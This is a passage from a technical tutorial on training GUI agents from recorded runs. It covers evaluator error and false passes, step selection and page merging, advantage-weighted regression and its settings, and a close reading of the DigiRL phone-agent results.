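AdaptRubric, the team's own method, sorts the instruction into one of eight categories, such as "create or modify" or "delete", and retrieves a checklist for that category. A model then adds at most two checks specific to the instruction, and a judge applies the combined list to up to ten screenshots. In one case, an agent was told to add text to the top of a note but put it below the existing text. The other methods passed the run because the text was there. AdaptRubric marked it as a failure because one of its checks covered the position.

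Showing ZeroGUI ten screenshots instead of two raised its accuracy by 5.9 points, the largest improvement in the table. AdaptRubric added another 1.7 points. Even the best combination, AdaptRubric with Gemini 3 Flash, got 9.2% of the runs wrong. AdaptRubric may have a small advantage on the test's phone tasks, because they come from one of the two phone benchmarks whose runs were used to create its checklists.

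Better judging hardly changed how many tasks the trained agents completed. Xiong and colleagues trained the same phone agent online with four judges. It completed 23.9% of the test tasks when trained with AdaptRubric, 23.1% with DigiRL's prompt, and 22.2% with each of the other two. The benchmark has about 117 tasks, so the agent completed 28, 27 and 26 tasks respectively.

### How a 3% error becomes 12%

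Suppose a weak agent makes 1,000 runs and 18% of them succeed, close to the 17.7% that DigiRL's starting agent achieved on shopping tasks. An evaluator that mislabels 3% of the successes and 3% of the failures would pass about 175 of the 180 successes and 25 of the 820 failures. About 12% of the runs it labels successful would therefore be failures.

In general, if p is the true success rate, f the share of failures that the evaluator passes and m the share of successes that it misses, then

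share of failures among passed runs = (1 − p)f / ((1 − p)f + p(1 − m)).

With the same 3% error rates and a true success rate of 50%, only 3% of the passed runs would be failures. The share is larger for a weaker agent because it has more failures for the evaluator to misjudge.

Real error rates can be much higher than 3%. On 113 AndroidWorld tasks, Xiong and colleagues found that AdaptRubric passed 11.2% of the failed runs and DigiRL's prompt passed 22.7%, both with a judge model of 32 billion parameters. Their accuracy figures imply that the two methods passed about 87% and 84% of the successes. Applying these rates to the weak agent gives:

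| Evaluator | Successes passed | Failures passed | Failures among passed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% errors each way | 175 | 25 | 12% |
| AdaptRubric's rates on AndroidWorld | 157 | 92 | 37% |
| DigiRL prompt's rates on AndroidWorld | 151 | 186 | 55% |

The last two rows suggest that a judge's accuracy may not transfer to other settings, though DigiRL's own labels were probably better. DigiRL used a different judge model on simpler tasks, and a weak agent's failures may be easier to spot than those of the stronger agents in the AndroidWorld test.

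Their evidence doesn't show how accurate the labels were. They give an average error of 2.8% against human judgment, but this compares overall success rates for each agent. In the first row above, the evaluator's labels give a success rate of 20% instead of 18%, although 12% of its passes are wrong. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. With the same true success rate, an evaluator that passed 10% of the failures and missed 45% of the successes would give a rate of 18.1%, but 45% of the runs it labeled successful would be failures. Judging an evaluator's labels as training data requires comparing its verdicts with a person's run by run, and counting the passed failures and missed successes separately.

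False passes do more harm here than missed successes. Filtered cloning imitates them as if they were real successes. Advantage weighting can give them some of the largest weights, because V is about 0.2 on screens where the agent usually fails, so a step from a run labeled successful gets an advantage of about 0.8. Missing five of 180 real successes does little harm by comparison. Manual review is therefore most useful on the runs that the evaluator passed. In the first example, 100 passed runs contain about twelve false passes, compared with two or three in 100 random runs.

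### Choosing steps and merging pages

Long runs are repetitive, and many of their steps have little to do with the goal. Weasel, a method by Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, keeps three steps from each run. It scores a step's importance by how close the page's text is in meaning to the instruction, as measured by a language model. It scores diversity by how much the pages, or the recorded answers, differ between two steps. It starts with the best-scoring pair, then adds the step that raises the total score most. The researchers also trimmed each page to the 60 entries on either side of the element that the expert used.

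The training set contained 10,000 of AgentTrek's 52,000 steps and did not cover the test benchmarks. The table gives success rates on WebArena-Lite. The random sample used the same trimmed pages and the same number of steps.

| Model | Before training | All 52,000 steps | Random 10,000 | Weasel 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.5% | 10.9% | 9.1% | 14.5% |
| Gemma3-4B | 6.7% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 11.5% |
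| Qwen3-8B | 16.4% | 17.7% | 16.5% | 21.2% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, training time fell from 136 hours to 12. Trimming the pages alone cut it to 62 hours, and using fewer steps accounted for the rest of the reduction. The gains in success are modest in absolute terms, since 14.5% against 9.1% on WebArena-Lite's 165 tasks is 24 completed tasks against 15. For Qwen3-8B, most of the gain depended on the rewritten reasoning described above, since selection without it reached only 17.0%. Trimming is also risky because it uses the expert's action to decide what to keep, and the agent doesn't have that action when it runs. When Qwen3-8B trained on all 52,000 trimmed steps, its success on the full WebArena benchmark fell from 18.2% to 12.7%.

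Weasel relies on good demonstrations and does not use outcomes, so a team that wants to combine it with advantage weighting should first fit the value network on the complete runs. Some advantage estimates compare a screen's value with that of the next screen, which a three-step selection may have removed.

Merging equivalent pages solves the problem of conflicting labels. Suppose two agents search a shop for Coca-Cola and sort the results by price, then one adds the right item to the cart and the other adds the wrong one. If each step takes its label from the outcome of its run, the same click on the same page counts as correct in one run and wrong in the other. In *TGPO*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found such conflicting labels on 38.7% of the data from Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 real websites, and on 27.0% of the data from 50 tasks on the Chinese shop Taobao.

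To fix this, they join several runs of the same task into a tree. Two pages become one node if their cleaned addresses match and either the screenshots are identical or the agent took the same effective actions since the address last changed. Each action branches from its node, so the tree shows where the runs began to differ. In effect, this recreates the tally of the ten mouse runs, with a success rate for every action on a page.

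To measure the effect of the tree's labels, Chen and colleagues trained with KTO, a method that learns from steps marked desirable or undesirable, once with the runs' own labels and once with labels from the tree. On Online-Mind2Web, success rose from 27.1% to 34.4%, about 22 more tasks out of 300. Plain imitation reached 31.8%, so KTO only became worth using after the merge. On the shop, success rose from 72.9% to 77.6%, or two to three tasks out of 50. They describe no split between training and test tasks, so the gains may be smaller on new tasks. (The full method adds preference training on pairs of actions from the tree.)

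The merging rule can merge pages that differ or separate pages that should be merged. Two visits to the same address with the same actions may show different prices or stock, and a rotating advertisement can make two otherwise identical screenshots differ. A team can check the rule by looking at a few dozen merged pages, and at pages with the same address that the rule kept separate.

### Noticing when records go stale

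A recorded click becomes useless if its button has moved or disappeared, and training on old screens teaches the model a layout it will no longer see. Rawles and colleagues tested a similar case by training an agent with behavioral cloning on runs from Android 10 to 12 and testing it on Android 13. Its actions matched the raters' 63.2% of the time, compared with 73.1% when training and test runs came from the same versions. On single-step tasks, the drop was only about three percentage points.

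Small changes to a web page's code can hurt performance even more. Furuta and colleagues added irrelevant coordinates to every element of the MiniWoB++ pages at test time. The success rate of the WebGUM version that reads only HTML dropped from 88.7% to 39.8%, and that of the version that also sees screenshots dropped from 94.2% to 62.6%. Extra HTML at the top of the page reduced success less, but the second version still fell to 71.8%.

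Three checks help to catch this early, and all of them need the date field.

- **Replay.** Each month, run the recorded actions of about 50 successful runs again on a safe copy or with read-only tasks, and count how many still reach the goal. Look at where the others stop. If many of them stop on the same page, that page has probably changed.
- **Test on newer runs.** Train on older runs and measure how often the model's actions match those in recent ones. A gap that widens with age points to drift.
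- **Test a frozen agent.** Run the same unchanged agent on a fixed set of live tasks at regular intervals, as the DigiRL team did. Small drops mean little. With 96 tasks and a success rate of about two-thirds, chance alone can produce a difference of up to 13 points between two tests with separately drawn tasks. Repeating the same tasks reduces the noise.

Outcome labels can also go out of date. A run from June that opened the cheapest mouse was a success even if another mouse is cheaper now, but an evaluator that checks the live shop would mark it as a failure. Relabeling therefore has to rely on the stored screens.

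## Advantage-weighted regression step by step

Labeled runs give one outcome per attempt, but training needs a number for every step. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) derives that number from the optimization problem of finding the policy that improves most on the recorded behavior without moving far from it. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) derived the method this way in *Advantage-Weighted Regression* and tested it on simulated robots and animals.

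### From a limit on change to a weight

The improvement of a new policy π over the behavior policy μ equals the average advantage, measured against μ, of the actions π chooses on the screens it visits. Recorded runs don't show which screens π will visit, so Peng and colleagues average over the recorded screens instead. This gives nearly the right answer as long as π stays close to μ, which is why the problem limits how far π can move from μ.

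The limit applies to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies:

KL(π‖μ) = Σ π(a|s) · log(π(a|s) / μ(a|s)), summed over the actions a.

The divergence between π and μ is 0 when the policies are identical, grows as π shifts probability to actions that μ seldom took, and becomes infinite if π takes an action that μ never took. The task is to maximize the average advantage while keeping the average divergence at or below a fixed value ε.

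The usual way to solve such a problem is to turn the limit into a price. On each screen, π then maximizes

Σ π(a|s) · A(s, a) − β · KL(π‖μ),

where a larger β makes it more expensive to depart from μ. In theory every ε has a matching β. In practice, Peng and colleagues fix β and accept whatever divergence results. Setting the derivative for each probability to zero, with the condition that the probabilities add up to 1, gives log π = log μ + A/β plus a constant, and so

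π*(a|s) = μ(a|s) · exp(A(s, a)/β) / Z(s).

The best policy multiplies each action's probability under the behavior policy μ by exp(A/β), and Z(s) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. An action with probability 0 under μ stays at 0.

The last step is to train a network π to match π*, by minimizing KL(π*‖π) on the recorded screens. Because π* is μ times a factor, and the recorded actions are samples from μ, this comes down to

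loss = − average over recorded steps of exp(A(s, a)/β) · log π(a|s).

Training does not require the probabilities that μ gave to its actions. For a language model, log π(a|s) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens that spell out the action, so the loss is the ordinary fine-tuning loss for each recorded action multiplied by a single weight.

Peng and colleagues leave Z(s) out of this loss. Leaving it out makes no difference on a single screen, because Z(s) scales all the actions there equally. But one network handles all screens, and Z(s) is largest where the actions differ most in advantage, so those screens have more influence on the network when Z(s) is left out.

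### The weights for the ten mouse runs

On the results page of the online shop, seven of the ten recorded runs clicked the first result (advantage −0.16) and three sorted by price (advantage +0.37). At β = 0.5, the weights are exp(−0.16/0.5) ≈ 0.73 and exp(0.37/0.5) ≈ 2.08. Multiplying each weight by the action's frequency gives 0.7 × 0.73 ≈ 0.51 for clicking and 0.3 × 2.08 ≈ 0.62 for sorting, so sorting gets 0.62/1.13, or about 55%, of the total weight.

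| Training | Weight for clicking | Weight for sorting | Probability of sorting | KL divergence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 1 | 1 | 30% | 0 | 0.30 |
| AWR, β = 1 | 0.85 | 1.44 | 42% | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| AWR, β = 0.5 | 0.73 | 2.08 | 55% | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Filtered behavior cloning | 0.48 | 2.22 | 67% | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| AWR, β = 0.1 | 0.21 | 39.1 | 99% | 1.13 | 0.66 |

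The success rates assume that nothing changes after the results page. A policy that always sorts would have a divergence of 1.20, so β = 0.1 nearly removes the limit on how far the policy can move from the recorded behavior. In this example, AWR beats filtered behavior cloning, which deletes the failed runs, only at low temperatures. At β = 0.5, AWR does worse.

For the results page, Z(s) is 1.14 at β = 0.5 and 11.9 at β = 0.1. If Z(s) is left out, the results page at β = 0.1 counts about twelve times as much in the loss as an equally common page on which every action is equally good.

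### Filtered behavior cloning as a weighting

The filtered row has weights too, because deleting failed runs is itself a way of weighting actions by outcome. Among the successful runs that pass through a screen, the share that took action a is

μ(a|s) × (chance of success after a) / (chance of success from the screen).

With rewards of 0 and 1 and no discount, those two chances are Q(s, a) and V(s). Filtering therefore multiplies each action's probability by Q/V. For sorting, this factor is 0.67/0.30 ≈ 2.22, which raises the action's probability from 30% to 67%. For clicking, it is 0.14/0.30 ≈ 0.48, which lowers the probability from 70% to 33%.

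Since Q = V + A, the factor Q/V equals 1 + A/V. For small advantages, exp(A/β) is approximately 1 + A/β, so filtered cloning behaves roughly like AWR with a temperature of V(s), which varies by screen. On the results page, V is 0.30, and AWR would match filtering's 67% at β = 0.34.

Filtering and AWR differ most on very easy and very hard screens, because filtering depends on the ratio between two Q-values and AWR on their difference. On an easy screen where one action always succeeds and another succeeds 80% of the time, filtering multiplies the odds in favor of the better action by 1.25, and AWR at β = 0.1 multiplies them by 7.4. On a hard screen with success rates of 10% and 2%, filtering multiplies the odds by 5 and AWR by only 2.2. AWR thus adds the most where the recorded agent already succeeds often but still makes some avoidable mistakes. For a weak agent, filtering alone strongly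 favors the better actions.

Filtering also changes how much each screen counts. If 90% of runs from one screen succeed and 10% from another, filtering keeps 90% of the first screen's steps and 10% of the second's. AWR, by contrast, gives an average action a weight of 1 on either screen.

### The algorithm in four steps

Peng and colleagues run AWR as a loop that collects about 2,000 new steps with the current policy, adds them to a store of the 50,000 most recent steps, and updates the value network and then the policy. The offline version skips the collection and uses a fixed set of recorded runs as the store. In tests with a million recorded steps per task, the resulting policies matched or beat the agent that made the recordings.

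1. **Fit V.** Train a network to predict a run's final outcome from the instruction, the current screen and the history. Use all the runs, including the failures.
2. **Estimate the advantages.** For each recorded step, compare what happened afterward with V, using one of the estimators described below.
3. **Compute the weights.** Take exp(A/β) for each step and cap it at a maximum, because a few enormous weights can destabilize training.
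4. **Fine-tune the policy.** Train the model to reproduce the recorded actions, multiplying the loss of each by its weight. The weights act as constants here, so the policy's loss does not change the value network.

The agent needs the value network only during training, and the network can be small. For the robot method in *OGPO*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) attached a small value head to a pretrained model, froze the rest of the model, and trained the head for 3,000 steps before fine-tuning the policy.

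When several people or agents recorded the trajectories, each has its own value function V. Peng and colleagues fit a single V to all the data, which amounts to averaging the separate ones, with each source counting more on the screens it visits more often. A step that is ordinary for a strong source then gets a positive advantage on any screen that weaker sources also visit.

In a variant of step 4, *Learning to Fold* (2026), a solution to a robotics competition, applies the weights when choosing which records to load, so a record with twice the weight is loaded twice as often. On average this is equivalent to weighting the loss, and it suits screenshots because it avoids decoding images that would hardly affect training. Anything else the model learns from the same batches, such as a prediction of success, then needs a correction, because the batches contain a larger share of high-weight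 records than the full dataset does.

### Three ways to estimate the advantage

All three estimators start from V but use different evidence about what followed the action.

The **final-outcome estimate** is R − V(s), where R is the reward at the end of the run. R is an unbiased sample of Q because it is the reward that actually followed the action. An error in V(s) shifts the estimates for all actions on that screen equally, so it does not change their order. However, the estimate has high variance because R also depends on everything that happened later. If a sorting step succeeds two times in three, its outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.47, almost as large as the 0.52 gap between sorting and clicking.

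The **one-step estimate** is r + V(next screen) − V(current screen), where r is the reward for the step. Using one prediction to correct another like this is called bootstrapping. The estimate has low variance because V(next screen) already averages over what could happen later in the run. But if the network's value for the next screen is wrong, the estimate is biased, and averaging over many runs does not remove the bias.

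Two of the mouse runs show the difference, assuming the network has learned the correct values.

| Recorded step | Advantage from all ten runs | Final-outcome estimate | One-step estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks the first result, then finds the cheaper mouse | −0.16 | +0.70 | −0.16 |
| Sorts by price, then opens a wired mouse | +0.37 | −0.30 | +0.37 |

The one-step estimate assigns the failure of the sorting run to the step that opened the wired mouse, where V falls from 0.67 to 0. But only three runs reached the sorted page. If the network gave that page a V of 0.25 instead of 0.67, every sorting step would get an advantage of −0.05, and training would favor those steps less than an average action.

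A **mixture** adds up the one-step estimates from the current step onward and gives less weight to later ones:

A = δ₀ + λδ₁ + λ²δ₂ + …,

where δ₀ is the one-step estimate for the current step, δ₁ the one for the next, and λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 this is the one-step estimate. At λ = 1 the values of the intermediate screens cancel out and leave the final-outcome estimate. Peng and colleagues use λ = 0.95, so the estimate for a step ten steps later counts 0.60 as much as the current one. In their ablation, final outcomes worked somewhat worse overall but remained competitive on some tasks.

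This choice matters when rewards are 0 or 1. The table of weights for the mouse example used advantages from all ten runs. If training uses final outcomes instead, each step's weight depends on whether its own run succeeded. At β = 0.5, the probability of sorting is 54%, about the same as before. At β = 0.1, it is 67% instead of 99%, because each step from a successful run has a weight of about 1,100 and each step from a failed run about 0.05. The failed runs then have almost no effect, so training is practically filtered behavior cloning. Lowering β further can't raise the probability above 67%.

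With final outcomes, AWR applies the exponential to a single outcome when it should apply it to the average outcome, a source of bias that Peng and colleagues acknowledge. An experiment that uses final outcomes and a low temperature therefore tests something very close to filtered cloning, even if it is described as advantage-weighted. To get more from AWR on these tasks, the advantage estimate has to share information between runs, as the one-step and mixed estimates do through V.

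### DigiRL's version

In DigiRL, Bai and colleagues keep the weighted-cloning idea but change each of the four steps. They train two value networks. One predicts success from the instruction alone, and the other from the instruction and the current state. Both are small networks on top of a frozen image encoder and a pretrained text model, and both learn from final outcomes with a cross-entropy loss:

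loss = −[r · log V + (1 − r) · log(1 − V)],

where r is the run's reward. This loss treats the value as a probability, and like squared error it is lowest when V equals the true chance of success. It punishes confident mistakes more. If the network predicts 0.99 for a run that fails, the cross-entropy is 4.6 and the squared error 0.98.

The advantage of a step combines the final outcome with the one-step estimate:

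A = w + (1 − w) · (V(next screen) + r_h − V(current screen)), with w = λ^(H−h) · r_H.

Here r_h is the reward at step h, r_H is the reward at the end of the run, and H − h is the number of steps left. Bai and colleagues set λ to 0.5. In a failed run w is 0, so only the one-step estimate counts. In a successful run the outcome counts fully at the last step, and its weight halves with each step before that. Steps near the end therefore get most of the credit, and earlier steps depend on the value network.

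The policy then learns only from steps with A above 1/H, all weighted equally, where H is now the maximum number of steps per run (10 for the general tasks and 20 for shopping). The threshold replaces exp(A/β), so there is no temperature to tune. 1/H can be read as the average gain per step in a run whose chance of success climbs from 0 to 1 over H steps. In the DigiRL ablation, the threshold did about as well as the best exponential weighting found after extensive temperature tuning.

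For shopping tasks, the filter's threshold is 0.05, and the formula gives the change in V that a step needs to pass.

| Steps left in the run | Share of credit from the outcome, w | A step passes if V changes by more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (successful run) | 1 | always passes |
| 1 (successful run) | 0.50 | −0.90 |
| 2 (successful run) | 0.25 | −0.27 |
| 3 (successful run) | 0.13 | −0.09 |
| 4 (successful run) | 0.06 | −0.01 |
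| 5 (successful run) | 0.03 | +0.02 |
| Any earlier than the last (failed run) | 0 | +0.05 |

DigiRL's successful shopping runs averaged about seven steps. In a run of that length, the first two steps pass the filter only if they raise V, and the last five pass unless the value network estimates a clear loss. If success followed one step later, the lucky click in the mouse example would pass with an estimated advantage of 0.42, although its true advantage is negative. If success took five more steps, the estimate would be −0.12 and the filter would drop the click. The step filter is therefore good at removing early detours from successful runs but much worse at removing late ones.

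Before the step filter, DigiRL applies a **task-level filter** during live training. It scores each run by r_H − V(instruction), the outcome minus the chance of success predicted from the instruction alone, and keeps the runs with the highest scores. A success scores 0.9 on a task the agent completes 10% of the time and 0.1 on a task it completes 90% of the time. Bai and colleagues added this filter because the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, and more data on tasks the agent had already mastered slowed learning. The filter keeps failed runs only if the cut-off is far enough down the ranking.

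In the offline phase, DigiRL skips the task-level filter and the policy learns from all the successful runs. The step threshold presumably still applies, since Bai and colleagues mention dropping only the task-level filter. If so, this phase differs from filtered behavior cloning only in using the step threshold and training the value networks.

The procedure has few settings. In each live round, the agent collects 16 runs, and each value network gets 5 updates and the policy gets 20, with batches of 128 steps.

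### Reward-weighted regression, AWAC and implicit Q-learning

AWR is one of several methods that imitate recorded actions with exponential weights and differ mainly in how they obtain the exponent.

| Method | Exponent (before dividing by β) | How it is estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-weighted regression | R | The return itself, with no baseline |
| AWR | R − V | The return, or a λ mixture, minus a V fitted to recorded returns |
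| AWAC | Q − V | A bootstrapped Q-network for the current policy; V is its average over that policy's own actions |
| Implicit Q-learning | Q − V | A bootstrapped Q-network; V leans toward the better recorded actions |

*Reward-weighted regression*, which Peters and Schaal published in 2007, is the oldest of these. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) adapts the idea to language models that learn from logged conversations. Reward-weighted regression has no baseline, so easy screens dominate training. At β = 0.5, it gives an average step a weight of about 6 on a screen with V = 0.9 and about 1.2 on a screen with V = 0.1, while AWR gives it a weight of 1 on both. The baseline doesn't change the order of the actions within one screen, because it divides all their weights by the same number. But when Peng and colleagues trained networks without it,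 performance clearly dropped. On a simulated running robot, AWR scored 9,136 and reward-weighted regression 1,400, though AWR also reuses older data, which contributes to the difference.

*AWAC* (advantage-weighted actor-critic; Nair, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) learns Q for the policy being trained, so its advantages can stay current as the policy improves. This requires evaluating the Q-network on actions the new policy might take, including some that no recorded run contains, for which its values are unreliable.

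*Implicit Q-learning* avoids such questions by using only recorded actions. *AWLS* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the implicit Q-learning estimator to improve robot policies. The network for V minimizes |τ − 1{u < 0}| · u², where u = Q − V and 1{u < 0} is 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ above 0.5, the loss counts errors more when Q is above V, which pulls V upward. On the mouse page, τ = 0.9 would raise V from 0.30 to 0.56, closer to the 0.67 for sorting. The gap between the two actions stays at 0.52, so for a given β the policy on this page doesn't change. The earlier steps do change, because a step that leads to the results page now gets credit for what a good action there can achieve, even if most recorded runs chose a poor one. This lets implicit Q-learning combine a good beginning from one run with a good ending from another.

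### Settings in recent work

Most published settings come from simulated control and robot arms, so they are starting points for a web or phone agent and not recommendations.

| Work | Treatment of the advantages | Temperature β | Range of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | None | 0.05 | Up to 20 |
| Gao and colleagues | Normalized, then clipped at 3 | 1 | Up to 20 |
| Tang and colleagues | Rescaled to between 0 and 1 in each batch | 1/3 | 1 to 20 |
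| DigiRL | Threshold at 1/H | None | 0 or 1 |

Some papers write the weight as exp(βA), so a larger β means a stronger preference. Tang and colleagues do this, so their β of 3 appears in the table as 1/3. Copying a β without checking the formula would make the preference much too weak or much too strong.

The effect of the temperature β also depends on the scale of the advantages. With rewards of 0 and 1, no advantage can exceed 1, so at β = 1 no weight can exceed about 2.7. At β = 0.05, an advantage of 0.15 reaches the cap of 20. If a team changes its rewards to −1 and +1, it must double β to keep the same weights.

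The spread of the weights is therefore the first thing to check. A common measure is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which equals the number of steps if all weights are the same and approaches 1 if a single step has nearly all the weight. For the ten mouse runs it is 7.7 at β = 0.5 and 3.1 at β = 0.1, where the three sorting steps have almost all the weight. If the effective sample size is nearly the full batch, the temperature is too high and the method is plain cloning. If it is only a few steps per batch, the temperature is probably too low. Sudden jumps in the loss and very different results across random seeds are also signs that the temperature is too low.

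A low effective sample size is not always a fault. *Beyond Success Rates* (Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) tested 64 combinations of learning rate and temperature for each of several offline methods. For a version of implicit Q-learning on a simulated manipulation task, the effective sample size averaged 13% of the batch and the top 5% of steps held 56% of the weight, yet the best combination succeeded 87% of the time. On a maze task, the weights were similarly concentrated, but the best combination succeeded 70% of the time, and only 3% of the combinations came within a tenth of that. Heavy concentration helps if the highest-weighted steps are good. For a browser agent, a person can check this by reading the 50 steps with the largest weights.

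The **weight cap** is too low if a large share of steps reach it, because those steps then count equally and the weighting acts as a filter. For example, with β = 0.05 and final outcomes, every step of a successful run on a screen with V below 0.85 gets the maximum weight of 20. If the cap is too high, rare steps with huge weights cause the same jumps in the loss as a low temperature.

**Clipping** limits the advantage before the exponential and can make the cap on the weight redundant. Gao and colleagues clip at 3 with β = 1, so the largest weight before capping is exp(3) ≈ 20.1, almost exactly their cap. If they halved β, the cap would take effect at a normalized advantage of 1.5. Clipping is too tight if many advantages are exactly at the limit.

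**Normalization** removes the dependence on the reward scale, but it can also amplify noise. Tang and colleagues' rescaling always gives the step with the highest estimated advantage in a batch a weight of about 20 and the step with the lowest a weight of 1, even if all the true advantages are 0, as they are when the data contains only successful runs. A single extreme value can also squeeze the others together. If one advantage is 0.9 and the rest lie within 0.05 of zero, the rest get weights between 1 and about 1.4. *ARM* (2026), another robot method, reduces this risk by setting limits at two standard deviations from the batch average and clipping values beyond them. Its weights rise linearly from 0 to 1, so no step counts more than twice as much as an average one.

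Run length can also distort the weights. If every step of a run gets the run's final-outcome advantage, a 20-step run has four times the influence of a 5-step run with the same advantage. *How Complete Must an Environment Be to Train a Capable GUI Agent?* (2026) corrects this in online training by multiplying each run's advantage by the average run length divided by its own, so that runs with equal advantages count equally. The same correction works offline when applied to the weight rather than to the advantage inside the exponential. Without it, an agent trained mostly on long, meandering successes may learn to take unnecessary steps.

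The share of steps that pass DigiRL's threshold is worth monitoring. If nearly all steps in successful runs pass, the method has become filtered cloning. If hardly any pass, the value network probably predicts almost the same chance of success on every screen.

Some teams also mix the weighted loss with plain cloning, to keep the model from forgetting how to produce valid actions. Gao and colleagues give plain cloning on successful demonstrations 40% of the combined loss and the weighted loss 60%. On one group of simulated tasks, the agent trained with this mixture succeeded 92.3% of the time, compared with 79.6% when plain cloning's share was 10% and 82.5% when it was 60%.

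The most informative test of the weights is to shuffle the advantages among the recorded steps and train again. This keeps the spread of the weights but destroys their connection to the actions. In Tang and colleagues' experiment on four simulated hand tasks, the full method succeeded 62.2% of the time, compared with 55.3% with shuffled advantages and 55.9% with equal weights, about the same as the policy before this training. Training on only the half of the steps with the highest advantages gave 60.2%. The 2-point gap between that filter and the exponential weights is about five of the 240 test episodes (20 per task in each of three training runs), too small to show that the exact shape of the weights mattered.

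## What the phone experiments show

DigiRL was the first system to apply advantage-based training to real phone tasks at scale, and later phone experiments compare against it. Bai and colleagues reported that it raised an agent's success rate on shopping tasks from 17.7% to 67.2%. Several changes together produced that rise, and comparisons within the same experiment can separate the effects of most of them.

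### How the experiment worked

The starting agent was AutoUI, a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose image encoder, with 1.1 billion of those parameters, stayed frozen during training. AutoUI had already learned from human demonstrations, including those in Android in the Wild. Bai and colleagues took two groups of instructions from that collection. The general tasks involve finding information or opening an app, for example "What's on the menu at Burger King?". The shopping tasks involve visiting one of five American shops online.

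Bai and colleagues compared DigiRL with filtered behavior cloning, starting both methods from AutoUI. In the offline version, each method trained on a fixed set of runs that AutoUI had produced in emulators, 1,552 for the general tasks and 1,296 for shopping. In the live version, each method started with a smaller recorded set (608 and 528 runs) and then collected about 1,000 runs of its own. They repeated the offline trainings three times and the live ones twice, and tested every agent on the first 96 training and first 96 test instructions of each task group. The table gives success rates in percent, with the spread between repeated trainings after the ± sign.

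| Tasks | AutoUI, before further training | Filtered cloning, offline | DigiRL, offline | Filtered cloning, with live runs | DigiRL, with live runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, training | 12.5 | 51.7 ± 5.4 | 46.9 ± 5.6 | 53.5 ± 0.8 | 63.5 ± 0.0 |
| General, test | 14.6 | 50.7 ± 1.8 | 62.8 ± 1.0 | 61.5 ± 1.1 | 71.9 ± 1.1 |
| Shopping, training | 14.6 | 44.7 ± 1.6 | 39.3 ± 6.0 | 53.6 ± 4.7 | 68.2 ± 6.8 |
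| Shopping, test | 17.7 | 45.8 ± 0.9 | 45.8 ± 6.6 | 57.8 ± 2.6 | 67.2 ± 1.5 |

### From 17.7% to 67.2%

On the shopping test tasks, filtered cloning offline took the agent from 17.7% to 45.8%. DigiRL also reached 45.8% offline, so its value networks and step filter added nothing there. Live runs raised filtered cloning by 12.0 points to 57.8%, and replacing it with DigiRL in the live version added another 9.4 points, for a final 67.2%. Copying successful recorded runs therefore produced 57% of the total rise, live runs about a quarter, and the differences between DigiRL and filtered cloning about a fifth.

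The first step is surprisingly large. AutoUI produced the recordings itself, so a clone of all its runs would have behaved much like AutoUI. The gain came from the evaluator, which picked out the successful runs. AutoUI's success rate on the training tasks was 14.6%, so only about 190 of the 1,296 runs were successful. However, small improvements per step add up over a run. If a task needs seven correct steps in a row, an agent that gets each step right 76% of the time succeeds in about 15% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 89% of the time succeeds in 44%.

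The comparison slightly favors the live step, because the live shopping agents trained on more runs than the offline ones (about 1,530 in total versus 1,296) and on more recent ones.

The final 9.4 points, DigiRL's lead over filtered cloning on live shopping tasks, are the least certain part of the split because Bai and colleagues report two different scores for DigiRL. The abstract and the results table give 67.2%, but the text of the results section gives 61.4%, which would cut the lead to 3.6 points. The lower figure is probably an error.

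### The general tasks point both ways

DigiRL's only clear offline win in the table was on the general test tasks, where it beat filtered cloning 62.8% to 50.7%. It lost on the general training tasks, 46.9% to 51.7%, and on the shopping training tasks. Oddly, DigiRL's agent did 16 points better on unfamiliar general instructions than on familiar ones, while filtered cloning showed no such gap. The 96 test instructions may just have suited DigiRL's agent.

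Across the four rows, DigiRL's offline margin was −4.8, +12.1, −5.4 and 0.0 points, an average of +0.5. With live runs, the margins were +10.0, +10.4, +14.6 and +9.4, an average of +11.1. DigiRL's extra components helped consistently only when the agent was also collecting its own data.

### Which components helped

The ablations may explain this. Bai and colleagues removed or replaced parts of DigiRL on the shopping tasks and compared learning curves over about 600 runs.

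| Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Add the task-level filter to filtered cloning | About 25% faster learning |
| Add the step-level advantages as well | About 12% better efficiency |
| Train the value networks with cross-entropy instead of squared error | About 12% better performance |
| Replace the threshold with exponential weights, after extensive temperature tuning | Nearly the same performance |
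| Use plain AWR, without the task-level filter or DigiRL's advantage estimate | Worse than the full method |

These percentages measure different things and can't be added together, but the largest effect came from the task-level filter, which favors successes on tasks the agent usually fails. This filter chooses among whole runs and doesn't compare the actions available on a screen. DigiRL skips it in the offline phase, which may be why the offline version improved so little on filtered cloning. A team could get much of the same effect without a value network by tracking each training task's success rate and sampling successes on the hard tasks more often.

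DigiRL's results are weak evidence for exponential weighting in particular, because the threshold did about as well as the tuned exponential weights and the reported agents used only the threshold.

The step filter seems to shorten runs. On the general test tasks, successful runs averaged 4.4 and 5.0 steps for the two agents trained with DigiRL, and 6.6 and 6.1 for the two trained with filtered cloning. On shopping tasks the ranges overlapped, at 7.2 and 6.6 steps for DigiRL and 6.9 and 9.6 for filtered cloning. A user would notice shorter runs, but success rates don't measure run length.

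On the general tasks, Bai and colleagues also compared training that started with recorded runs to training that was live from the beginning. The version with recordings learned faster, which saved emulator time, but both versions ended with similar success rates.

### How much 96 tasks can show

A success rate measured on a sample of tasks would change if the sample changed. For n tasks and a measured rate p, the usual 95% interval is

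p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

An agent that succeeds on 45.8% of 96 tasks has a 95% confidence interval of about 10 points either way, so its true success rate on tasks of this kind could be between about 36% and 56%. The interval would be about 5.6 points either way with 300 tasks and 3.1 with 1,000.

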